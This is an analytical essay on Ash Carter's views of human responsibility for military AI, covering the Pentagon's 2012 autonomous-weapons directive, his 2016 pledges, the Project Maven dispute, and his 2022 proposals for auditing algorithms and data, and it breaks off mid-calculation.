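# Ash Carter on Human Responsibility for Military AI

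## Ash Carter's career and his case for engineers working with the Pentagon

Ashton Carter (1954–2022) was an American physicist who served as US Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017. Carter (2022), in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, wrote that one of the questions reporters asked him most often as Secretary was whether the United States would build weapons that kill on their own. He answered that the Pentagon would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force. "I'll repeat yet again, since it keeps coming up," Carter (2016), in *Secretary of Defense Speech*, told a Washington conference that October, before promising that a human being would always take part in decisions about the use of force.

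How much that promise covers depends on how the terms are defined. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets that a human operator has selected. A pilot who picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the missile then steers itself. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each engagement before the weapon acts. The phrase is common in public debate but does not appear in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons that Carter signed in 2012. Campaigners draw the line elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) expresses concern about weapons that attack "without meaningful human control over individual attacks".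 Carter's "truly autonomous" matches none of these terms exactly, and the directive does not ban autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them.

Carter earned a doctorate in particle physics from Oxford in 1979 and moved into defence through two early jobs. In the 1980s he evaluated Star Wars, President Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against Soviet missiles, and concluded that it would not work. In the 1990s, under President Clinton, he ran the Pentagon programme that helped post-Soviet militaries protect and reduce the nuclear arsenals they had inherited. He returned in 2009 as Under Secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics (in effect the Pentagon's chief buyer), became Deputy Secretary in 2011 and left at the end of 2013. After his two years as Secretary he went to Harvard, where he directed the Belfer Center, a research centre on science and international affairs.

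### What the bomb physicists taught him

Carter explained his career by pointing to the people who trained him. When he started out, the senior figures in his field had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, or had come just after it. In *What I Learned from the People who Built the Atom Bomb*, Carter (2017) recalled that they were proud of a weapon that, as they saw it, had ended one world war and prevented another. They knew better than anyone what it could do, so they also worked on the hazards of nuclear technology, developing reconnaissance satellites to verify arms-control agreements and containment vessels to hold a reactor's radioactive leaks.

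He drew a general duty from this and developed it in his Ernest May Lecture to the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign-policy forum, in August 2018. *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good* (Carter, 2018) begins from the claim that people can direct technical progress but not stop it. Which technologies advance fastest depends on the purpose for which they are funded, whether curing disease, selling advertising or defending a country. The people who build a technology understand its dangers early and in detail. If they stay out of public decisions, lawyers, legislators and judges will make those decisions with less knowledge. Carter concluded that builders of a disruptive technology share responsibility for its effects on the public and should meet that responsibility by helping to govern it.

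Carter's argument is weakest in its last step, from the value of technical advice to the duty of engineers to work with the government. It is hard to dispute that technical advice improves public decisions, and Carter could cite his own work on Star Wars. But this shows only that some informed people should take part. It takes a further argument to show that a given engineer must, or must do so on the government's terms. The history he appealed to is mixed on this, because physicists who made different choices could all say they had taken responsibility for their science. Two of the mentors he named disagreed about Star Wars, which Edward Teller championed and Hans Bethe campaigned against. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project before it had produced a bomb and spent the rest of his life working against nuclear weapons.

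Carter also saw that most important technology in his mentors' day came from America, much of it from inside government, but that by 2018 it was commercial and global. He said some of the moral guidance would now have to come from entrepreneurs and companies. He preferred the term "public purpose" to "public policy" because "public policy" suggests that only governments act.

Carter saw the generation in between as the obstacle. He said that digital technology had grown out of the counterculture, and that its founders distrusted government and expected the public good to emerge by itself. In response, he pointed to the move from farm to factory, which he argued went well in the United States because reformers added child-labour laws, compulsory schooling, boards of public health and antitrust law to what inventors and investors had supplied. He was more hopeful about his students at Harvard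 and MIT, who wanted to do something "more consequential than get people to click on ads".

### Bridges to the technology industry

As Secretary, Carter tried to create ways for engineers to act on this duty. His motive was also practical. As chief buyer during the Afghan surge of 2010, he had worked to get armoured vehicles, surveillance balloons and dogs to the troops, and had learned that a ten-year procurement plan is little use when a war requires equipment in ten weeks. Beck (2024), a later director of the unit Carter founded, gave the strategic reason: advanced commercial technology was spreading worldwide, and China and Russia were investing heavily to cancel out American advantages. The same concern drove the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's programme to keep its military lead through new technology.

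The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, opened in Silicon Valley in August 2015. Its staff looked for companies that had never sold to the military, explained defence problems to them and helped them find funding. Pentagon officials were also meant to pick up the habits of startups. Christopher Kirchhoff, a former senior official in the unit, told the Lawfare podcast that the first goal was to prove that off-the-shelf commercial technology could work in military missions. One early call for proposals was for very small satellites and software to analyse the data they collected.

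Carter relaunched the unit in May 2016 as "DIUx 2.0". The first version could make introductions but struggled to turn them into contracts fast enough for startups. He appointed new leaders who reported directly to him, and the unit added an office in Boston and an outpost in Austin. The unit outlasted him and dropped "Experimental" from its name. It is less clear whether it changed the Pentagon much. Seven years after the unit's founding, a contributor to a Hoover Institution volume on defence budgeting asked whether the department resembled successful corporations that fail to shift to future technologies. Beck himself wrote in 2024 that it was time for the department's commercial technology efforts to "deliver the strategic impact the nation requires", which suggests that they had not yet done so.

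The Defense Digital Service brought technologists into the Pentagon for a "tour of duty" of a few months or a year. They worked on problems such as defending networks, or planning air strikes precisely enough to avoid harming civilians. KQED's *Former Secretary of Defense Takes Readers ‘Inside’ Pentagon* (2019) recounts that Carter also helped start Hack the Pentagon in 2016, a program that paid outsiders who found software bugs in Defense Department websites.

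The same year, he created the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders to advise the Secretary on which private-sector practices were worth copying. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, chaired it. Other members included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the retired admiral Bill McRaven. The Board held its first public meeting in October 2016, and by the end of the month Carter had adopted several of its proposals, including a recruiting drive for computer scientists and prize competitions in machine learning. The Board later drafted ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI. Although Carter's argument was about people who understand a technology because they build it, he gave most of the Board's seats to people who run institutions.

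At Harvard he started the Technology and Public Purpose Project, which took the argument beyond defence. Its stated aim was to ensure that people develop and manage disruptive technologies in ways that serve the overall public good. It drew on specialists from Harvard, MIT, Stanford, business and government, ran fellowships, and published short factsheets that explained new technologies to policymakers. Carter's model for this kind of work was the Office of Technology Assessment, where he had been an analyst early in his career. The office advised Congress on technical questions until Congress abolished it in the 1990s. In the lecture he blamed its absence for the feeble questions members had asked Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg earlier in 2018.

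Carter's 2019 memoir, *Inside the five-sided box*, has one chapter on being "a scientist in the Pentagon" and another on the country's high-tech edge, which he called "a necessity for strategic success". According to the publisher's announcement, carried by the Belfer Center, the book also looks ahead to the moral and policy issues that AI raises. Much of it is about making a huge organisation work. In *BOOK REVIEW*, written for The Cipher Brief, Saynisch highlighted how Carter, as a young physicist, risked his career by saying bluntly that Star Wars lacked technical merit, and how, as a buyer, he floated camera balloons over Afghan bases until enough drones arrived. In both stories, someone with technical training was in a position to decide, or at least to object.

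### The argument over Project Maven

In 2018 a large group of engineers objected to working with the Pentagon. Google had supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. The software detected "objects of interest" and flagged them for human analysts, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). In April, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in The New York Times that more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

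Global News printed the letter in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. The letter begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that the military could easily put the software to such uses once Google had delivered it. They did not think it mattered that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part. They argued that Google reached into the lives of billions of people who trusted it, and that it could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology".

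More than a thousand academics eventually signed *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, a letter published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They linked Maven to targeted killing, including strikes on people whom analysts select by patterns of behaviour seen from the air. They argued that better image recognition would not fix this practice because its faults are legal and political. They also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce human review.

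Google gave in to its employees in June, when Pichai announced that it would not renew the contract and would avoid AI for weapons, according to CNAS's *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet* (2018). That same month Bob Work, who had been Carter's deputy, complained that Google was creating a "moral hazard" for itself, as reported in Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). Carter gave his own reply in the August lecture and repeated it in November in *America Needs to Align Technology with a Public Purpose*, an Atlantic essay that the Belfer Center also carries. The lecture gives three reasons for engineers to work with the Pentagon, and the essay adds a fourth.

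Carter's reason closest to his life's work was that engineers can influence how the military uses AI. He argued that the military will use AI whoever builds it, and that people who understand AI can guide its use better than people who don't. Few understood it better than Google's staff, so he thought they should do the work and help to find solutions, as the atomic scientists had, instead of "sitting on the sidelines". The employees could accept nearly all of this, including the claim that the military would proceed without them, as Maven did without Google. But they would reject his unstated premise that building a system for the Pentagon gives the builder a say in how the Pentagon uses it.

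Carter had some evidence for that premise, but it came from technologists in the Defense Digital Service, who worked on sparing civilians from inside the department. A contractor's engineers hand over a product. Events in 2026 supported the employees on this point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the Pentagon had said the company does not "get to make operational decisions" about military use of its technology, TechRadar reported. In April, hundreds of Google employees urged Pichai to refuse classified military work altogether. Otherwise, they wrote in a letter quoted by Quartz (2026), harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". But refusal has a poor record too. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025, so the victory of 2018 lasted less than seven years.

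Carter's argument about China was blunter. He said that Google works in China, a Communist dictatorship with no boundary between companies and the army, so anyone who works there is working indirectly for the People's Liberation Army. He asked whether the employees were really more comfortable with that. He was still making the argument in July 2019, when the investor Peter Thiel accused Google of near-treason. The Washington Times (2019) reported Carter as saying that people who work in China cannot tell whether their project is military.

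If Carter's facts are right, his argument shows that Google was inconsistent, but the company could fix that either by joining Maven or by leaving China. The employees had asked Google not to build warfare technology for anyone. They could also point out that Carter was relying on their own premise. He complained that engineers in China lose control of what they make and cannot know what an army will do with it, and the employees had raised nearly the same objection to Maven in their letter. To object to the work in China but not to Maven, he needed a reason to trust the American military with the same power.

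Carter wrote in the Atlantic essay that the Pentagon is "defending our fellow citizens and common values", and in 2019 he spoke of a "duty to this country" and of being in debt to the society one lives in. Spelled out, his argument is that Google's employees live under the protection of the American military, that people who benefit from a common defence owe something towards it, and that skilled people owe their skills. Many of the signers might accept the first two premises. The third is much harder to defend, because citizens usually meet that obligation by paying taxes and obeying the law, and Carter praised students who meant to serve the public from private companies. The academics also objected that Google's users live all over the world, so the company's responsibilities should be as wide as its user base, and that an alliance with "one country's military" puts some of those users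 at risk for the sake of others.

Carter and the employees agreed that people who develop weapons share responsibility for the harm those weapons do. After Carter left office, Joe Felter, another former Pentagon official, asked him at a Stanford event whether the developer of an autonomous weapon or the person who decides to use it should be liable for the harm it does. "It's going to be a shared responsibility," Carter answered, according to CISAC's *Former Secretary of Defense Ash Carter Reflects on Government and Tech*. The employees had concluded that someone who will share the blame for a killing may refuse to supply the tools for it, and Carter's answer doesn't refute that.

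The reason Carter put first on both occasions was that the Pentagon already had rules. He said that his own directive bound the department, that Maven had to comply with it, and that "our nation takes its values to the battlefield". The employees could answer that their letter was about surveillance that helps others to kill, whoever gives the final order. The academics, in their prediction about human review, doubted that rules of this kind would hold under pressure, and a later Secretary can rewrite a Pentagon directive without asking Congress. Carter also told the Aspen audience that a human being must make the decision for every system capable of "executing or assisting" lethal force, but the text he signed in 2012 is looser. It asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

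## Human judgment over the use of force: the 2012 directive and Carter's pledge

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" came from a group of officers and civilians that the Pentagon convened in the spring of 2011 to write a policy on autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre led the group, according to the think tank CNAS in its introduction to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The work took eighteen months, and Carter, then Deputy Secretary, signed the resulting directive on 21 November 2012. He later wrote of "conceiving of" the directive, and he may well have set its aims, but Scharre's group drafted it.

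Carter did not oppose autonomy. As the Pentagon's chief buyer, he had commissioned a study from the Defense Science Board, a scientific advisory panel. In 2012 the board complained of "material obstacles" to the acceptance of autonomy inside the department. ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, which recounts this, argues that the directive helped clear those obstacles by signalling to developers and vendors that the Pentagon was serious about autonomous weapons.

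### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) has a central rule that engineers must design weapons to allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each shot. The glossary defines "operator" and "regression testing" but not "appropriate".

The engineering requirements are more definite. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. If engineers later change the software, they must test again that the safety features work. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. These rules are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits people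 or things that its operators did not mean to attack, and to stop an enemy from taking control of the weapon. In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch doubted that any test could recreate a real battlefield and an inventive opponent well enough to prove a weapon safe for civilians.

Weapons in three pre-approved categories go through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing process. Semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators pick the targets, may use any kind of force against any kind of target. Autonomous weapons under human supervision may defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, as long as they do not select people as targets. Autonomous weapons may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

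The Under Secretary for policy, the Under Secretary in charge of buying weapons and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, must all approve any other weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They must make sure that its design allows for appropriate human judgment, that the testing is adequate and that lawyers have reviewed it. In cases of "urgent military operational need" they can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive all these requirements except the legal review. Human Rights Watch called this a loophole within a loophole and pointed out that the directive doesn't define "urgent".

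CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes the review as "incredibly rigorous", while ICRAC's article finds the criteria little stricter than those for any other weapon. The article is right about the criteria, most of which a sensible buyer would apply to any complicated weapon. The review is unusual because three senior officials must approve the weapon twice, and any one of them can refuse. That would deter most programme managers, but its effect depends heavily on who holds the three jobs. In 2016 the chief buyer was Frank Kendall, who doubted in public whether the United States could safely insist on human control.

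### Three weapons under the rules

A warship's Phalanx gun detects an incoming missile and fires at it without waiting for anyone's approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. It still needs no senior review, because it defends a manned ship against an attack that leaves no time to deliberate, and an operator can stop it. This exemption would not cover the same gun defending an unmanned ship. Human Rights Watch did not object to such guns, which it classed as automatic because they run through a fixed sequence in a structured setting.

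Mistaken identity is the hard problem here. Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, points out that an autonomous air-defence system can engage a civilian airliner. The rule against selecting people as targets does not help if the system misidentifies the airliner as a missile. Only the supervisor can prevent the error, and a few seconds may be too little time to do so.

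The directive sets a stricter rule for an armed drone that loses its radio link. While the link works, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, because its operator chooses the targets. If the link fails, the drone may finish an attack on a target that an authorised operator had already selected, but it must not choose new ones. This rule is the closest the directive comes to Carter's later promise. It has a military disadvantage, since an enemy can prevent new attacks by jamming the link. T. K. Adams, a retired Army officer, had argued in 2001 that vulnerable radio links would make full autonomy necessary as a fallback.

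A munition that flies to an area, searches for people who fit a description and attacks those it finds would need all three signatures at both stages, because no operator has selected the targets and no pre-approved category covers the weapon. With those signatures, the Pentagon may build and use it. In the mid-2000s, according to ICRAC's article, Lockheed Martin was developing similar weapons for the Air Force and the Army, small missiles that would roam an area and attack generic targets such as tanks, radars or personnel. Both programmes ended amid legal, ethical and technical doubts, before the directive existed.

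A manufacturer might not need the signatures, because the directive counts a homing missile as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the intended targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. It does not limit the area the seeker may search or the sophistication of its software. ICRAC's article concludes that such weapons could cross the line into autonomy "as a matter of course", and adds that a trivial modification would let many semi-autonomous weapons fire without an operator. The directive forbids commanders to modify weapons in this way without senior approval, but this restricts only what commanders do, and the necessary hardware would already be in place.

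The two campaigning organisations interpreted the directive differently. Human Rights Watch called it a positive step and "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, though one that allowed waivers. ICRAC's article quotes a Defense Department spokesman who said the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". Human Rights Watch's description would be accurate if officials never approved such a weapon, but the spokesman's fits the text better. A moratorium stops everyone for a period, whereas the directive lets a weapon proceed as soon as the required officials approve it.

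### The pledges of 2016

Carter's public promises were much simpler. In September 2016, on the flight home from a trip to meet technology companies, he told reporters that where force was concerned "there will never be true autonomy, because there'll be human beings (in the loop)". Breaking Defense's *Killer Robots? ‘Never,’ Defense Secretary Carter Says* added the words in parentheses. At the Washington conference in October, Carter promised to "always have a human being in decision-making about the use of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*, apparently covering the same speech, reports that he promised a human being "in charge of the decision". That is a bigger promise, because a person in charge of a decision can stop it, while someone who took part in the decision-making may have finished months earlier.

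Either version of the pledge goes further than the directive, which lets three officials approve the munition that seeks out people. If the pledge means that a person must decide on each attack, nobody could approve that munition, and the pledge would also rule out the Phalanx. Yet Carter presented his pledge as a summary of the rules. "There will not be weapons that are autonomous," he said of the directive in a clip carried by GZERO Media's *Ash Carter Explains How the U.S. Military Uses Autonomous Weapons*. That is wrong under the Pentagon's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

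Carter did not write his pledge into the directive while he ran the department. The Department of Defense amended the directive in May 2017, a few months after he left, but only to update titles and references, so the pledge remained a statement of his intent as Secretary.

Pentagon leaders used these terms loosely. That same October, Carter's deputy, Bob Work, told The New York Times that for decisions over life and death "there will always be a man in the loop", in an interview excerpted in *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (Perlongo, 2016). In his 2022 essay, Carter called that formula "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible". He wrote that such a machine is meant to work faster and more accurately than people can, often without contact with them, so it is ridiculous to imagine a person in the circuitry "like a living chip".

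Carter's objection is unfair to the people who use the phrase. They usually mean that someone must approve each engagement, which is how armed drones worked in 2012. Such approval is infeasible for the Phalanx, but it can be done for a drone strike planned over several hours. The objection works against requiring approval for every weapon, but Carter wrote as though it ruled out the idea altogether.

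### A machine under orders

On the September flight, Carter outlined a view that could reconcile these statements. He said that a commander who sends out a subordinate unit, a manned aircraft or an autonomous system wants it to use the information on the spot. But the commander will "set things up (in advance)" with orders and instructions, so that whatever follows complies with the laws of armed conflict and American military doctrine.

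The same idea lay behind the Third Offset Strategy. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, traced the name to two earlier offsets. The United States had countered the Soviet army's numbers with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided conventional weapons from the 1970s. Russia and China were now close to matching the guided weapons, and Work expected the next advantage to come from AI and autonomy, through "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, described this as combining the distinct strengths of people and machines. In the version Carter and Work promoted, people supply the insight, objectives and guidance, and computers carry out the orders.

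On this view, the use of force is a series of decisions. People decide what to build, how to test it, where to send it, what it may attack and for how long. A machine may then fire if those decisions have set its limits. Carter said much the same at a 2020 event, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of AI, Ethics, and Defense*. He said a human being has to be involved "at some stage", but not as a chip in a circuit diagram, because "it's a different kind of responsibility". Carter didn't define "true autonomy", but his statements are consistent only if it means something like a machine setting its own purposes or ignoring its limits.

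This reading works for fast weapons. Nobody can approve each shot at a salvo of missiles, so the crew has to exercise judgment earlier, when it decides whether to switch the gun on and what it may fire at. But on this reading the pledge forbids very little. It also allows the munition that searches for and attacks people, provided that a commander chose the area, the hours and the description of the target. ICRAC's article had already suggested that the "appropriate level" might turn out to be the decision to send a robot on a mission and let it pick its targets. Most people who heard a Secretary of Defense say "never" would have thought he was ruling that out.

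The comparison with soldiers is also flawed, because commanders can delegate to soldiers partly because they know roughly how soldiers go wrong, and machines fail in different ways. In *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), Breaking Defense recounts an example that Kendall borrowed from the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency: an advanced image-analysis program identified a baby with a toothbrush as a young boy with a baseball bat. An officer writing orders for a human patrol would not think to guard against that mistake. A soldier, unlike a machine, can also notice that an order no longer fits the situation, or refuse an unlawful one. The directive's testing rules address the unfamiliar failures by requiring engineers to look for unexpected behaviour before the weapon reaches a commander. They address the machine's lack of a soldier's judgment only by requiring the weapon to stop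 or ask for help when it cannot finish in time.

General David Perkins, who ran Army training, offered a better precedent in the same report. He said an artillery shell is autonomous once it has left the barrel, and if a school bus drives in front of it, he can do nothing. Armies have always released force they cannot recall, and they manage the risk through planning. But a gunner chooses where the shell will land, while the hunting munition selects whom to kill after the last human decision. Carter needed to explain why that choice can safely be left to software.

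The chain of decisions is also Carter's best reply to the complaint that "appropriate" is vague. Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator watching a dozen autonomous weapons would meet the standard, and the directive does not settle this. Carter wrote in 2022 that the language was chosen to suggest "more practical forms" of human judgment than a man in the loop. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since one standard has to cover both the ship's gun and the drone. The campaigners' alternative, "meaningful human control", is not very precise either. Kendall, who wrongly described it as existing policy, raised the example of a missile that searches a few hundred square metres for an armoured vehicle, but did not know whether the phrase would cover it.

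Still, by 2016 Human Rights Watch had attached its phrase to "individual attacks", which means a person must exercise control each time. The directive specifies nothing comparable for weapons in senior review, where officials most need guidance. Scharre himself acknowledged part of the difficulty in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*, saying that the directive gives the department a process for reviewing weapons but does not answer the "overarching" question of its policy on autonomy.

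### The fear of a handicap

Kendall made the opposite objection. He told an Army conference in August 2016 about an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he said, according to Breaking Defense. He argued that other countries would do it, and that the United States would be at "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not. A Pentagon spokesman quickly said that Kendall had not proposed a policy change.

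The worry about speed had some basis. Work had described how Ukrainian commanders came under artillery fire within minutes of using their radios. An essay in War on the Rocks that summer called the problem "a sort of prisoner's dilemma". In such a dilemma, each side does better by building the weapons whatever the other does, so both build them, even though both would prefer that neither did. Kevin Schieman's reply, *Killer Robots: Our Ethics Aren't the Problem* (2016), disputed the essay's complaint about excessive ethical restraint.

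A reporter raised the argument with Carter on the September flight, and he answered with the comparison to subordinates. He added that autonomous decision-making would come first in work that does not involve lethal force, such as scanning networks for weaknesses. Work, his deputy, answered that people and machines together would beat machines alone. Kendall thought that might be right for the time being, but he did not know "how long it will be true". Neither Carter nor Work offered evidence that it would last.

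Carter's comparison answers Kendall if the pledge allows human judgment to come before the battle. The Israeli tank could then fire back immediately, within limits its commander had set, and would lose no time to an enemy's robot. (It would need senior review if it might select people as targets.) The tank would be at a disadvantage only if a person had to approve each shot, which is probably what the public thought Carter was promising. He could not use the same promise both to reassure the public, which required this strict meaning, and to answer Kendall, which required the looser one.

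Part of the disadvantage Kendall described would remain even then. He said that an enemy who worries less about killing civilians can decide more quickly. That disadvantage comes from obeying the law of war, and it would exist even if every weapon had a human operator. Army leaders accepted it openly. The Army's Under Secretary, Patrick Murphy, said that protecting civilians was "not something we're going to compromise". His answer is better than Carter's because it admits that restraint may put the military at a disadvantage and accepts that. When the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin suggested at the 2020 event that AI with built-in human control might be slower than an adversary's, Carter talked about the value of government and did not address speed.

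Public opinion gave Carter another reason for confidence. "I'm certain our public will insist on a human being involved," he said at an Atlantic magazine event, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need for a Human in the Loop*. A national poll in May 2013 gives his view some support. Americans who opposed autonomous weapons outnumbered supporters by two to one, and people with military ties were especially likely to be strongly opposed. But no enemy was using such weapons against American troops that year.

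Peter Singer, a specialist on future warfare, cited a discouraging precedent in a New York Times article excerpted in New America's *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (2016). Americans had regarded Germany's unrestricted submarine attacks on civilian ships in the First World War as barbaric, and the United States later helped negotiate a treaty against the practice. Six hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American military ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Carter's pledge made no provision for such an emergency, but the directive allows three officials to approve a weapon that he had said the country would never use, and in an emergency the Deputy Secretary can waive every requirement for their approval except the legal review.

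## Responsibility for errors: Carter's 2022 essay on AI-assisted decisions

In a 2022 essay for *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Carter wrote that while conceiving the directive, he imagined facing news cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed innocent bystanders. He pictured reporters asking who was responsible and himself replying, "It's tragic, but it's not our fault: the machine did it." Carter called that reply unacceptable and immoral, and went on to describe what officials and engineers would have to do beforehand to have a better answer.

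His argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is immoral to excuse a wrongful death by saying that the machine did it.
2. Governments and companies are going to use AI anyway, for more and more purposes.
3. Nobody can usually retrace the steps by which an AI system reached its conclusion.
4. People can still limit its errors through the way they design it, check it and choose where to use it.
5. So the newness and complexity of AI excuse no one, and a tragic outcome is defensible only if people used these methods with care.

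Carter began by rejecting the excuse that the machine was to blame, but he spent most of the essay developing another. He asked what would be a "good reason" to soften the penalty for people who designed and sold a technology that made a tragic error, or to excuse them altogether, and his answer was careful engineering. After a fatal error, an official could say that the department had checked the algorithm, the data and the intended use. Whether this is any better than blaming the machine depends on how effective the checks are.

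### Algorithms: buyers, checkers and the 737 Max

Carter wanted ethics to be a design criterion from the start. In his experience, specialists who say "it can't be done" usually manage it once the buyer makes the feature a condition of purchase or gives it weight in comparing bids. These two methods differ more than he allowed, because a supplier who fails a condition loses the contract, while one who scores badly on a weighted factor can make up for it on price. A condition also has to be measurable, so it is much harder to require good judgment about civilian lives than to require that software wrongly flag no more than one vehicle in a thousand in trials.

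Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, has since given the idea some support. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, he said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Suppliers have little reason to offer them unasked. Carter thought that a sound design process should reduce a developer's liability, but Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points out that military contractors are already indemnified against product liability. The buyer therefore has to press for these features, and Carter did not say what would happen if the buyer took no interest.

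Carter modeled his approach to checking AI on the handling of nuclear weapons. Two people qualified in the same specialty must be present whenever anyone repairs, moves or even touches an American nuclear bomb, and Carter recalled that even as Secretary of Defense he could not be alone with one. The bombs also have coded locks, so that design and process back each other up. He recommended the same combination for AI, with established design principles, redundant safeguards and two or more checkers of equal training.

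The comparison is only partly apt. The two-person rule works because each person can see what the other is doing, but a second engineer is no better able than the first to see why a neural network classified a lorry as a missile launcher. Equal training makes both engineers competent, but if they learned the same methods and test on the same images, they will probably miss the same fault.

Carter's example of a failed process was the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight controls reportedly caused two crashes in close succession. As he told it, the software's designers had dropped an established requirement for readings from two redundant sensors, and the Federal Aviation Administration had supposedly not required experts to check thoroughly how the new version differed from the old one in flight. The errors were certainly preventable, but the example is awkward for Carter because aviation already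 had the kind of process he was recommending to AI companies, and people failed to follow it.

Carter also proposed industry-wide standards, with the government helping to certify that products meet them, because companies hide their algorithms and data from competitors. Regulators already handle the secrets of rival firms, and the Food and Drug Administration tests vaccines for safety and efficacy before anyone can sell them. Carter did not discuss the conflict of interest that would arise with weapons, where the government would be certifying a product it had ordered and was eager to use.

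Carter's most ambitious proposal was a "checking AI", which would run a system through large numbers of inputs and look for odd results, without anyone having to understand the system's inner workings. Such a tool can find faults, but it cannot show that none remain. Even for black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2^10,000 possibilities, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A checker can try only a tiny sample of them, and people choose that sample or train the program that chooses it. Crootof describes a DARPA test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. They turned somersaults, hid under a cardboard box or, in one case, pretended to be a fir tree. A checking AI trained only on examples of Marines walking might well have missed these failures.

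### Data: the school at Minab

Carter also thought the data should be audited, beginning with where they came from. Auditors should ask whether the data cover every kind of case, including rare ones, and whether any are biased, outdated or unrepresentative. They should find out how the data were labeled, since in most data sets a person at some point decided what each item was ("is this a dog or cat?"). They should also check that the training data match the data the system will process in use. Carter allowed that bad data might yield useful hints, but said nobody should rely on them for decisions in sensitive applications.

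Something close to the scene Carter imagined took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. A strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor; other counts are higher. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the software helped them identify the most important targets and choose the weapons.

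The military's records still listed the school as an Iranian military site. An analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that an internet search could have revealed the school. The targeting platform had alerts prompting staff to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

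Carter's checklist includes "outdated", and the audit he described would very likely have caught this record, which is good evidence for his claim that ordinary methods can limit errors. But the Pentagon had the alerts, and officials could skip them.

The military has since started using something like Carter's checking AI. Maven now reassesses the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven cannot correct the official databases, so someone still has to act on the flag, and that step reportedly failed in February.

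### Applications: why the same error rate can be harmless or deadly

Carter wanted more scrutiny where the stakes were higher. Entertainment and advertising can tolerate many errors. In commerce and parts of finance, errors mostly cost money, and companies can price that in. He asked for much more care in the use of force, policing, health care, self-driving vehicles, decisions about credit, housing and jobs, and parts of political life. He noted that the companies that led applied AI came from advertising, where it hardly matters if software shows an advert to someone who won't buy.

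As an invented example, suppose software monitors 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them hostile. It correctly flags 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

- Hostile vehicles flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- Harmless vehicles flagged: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5
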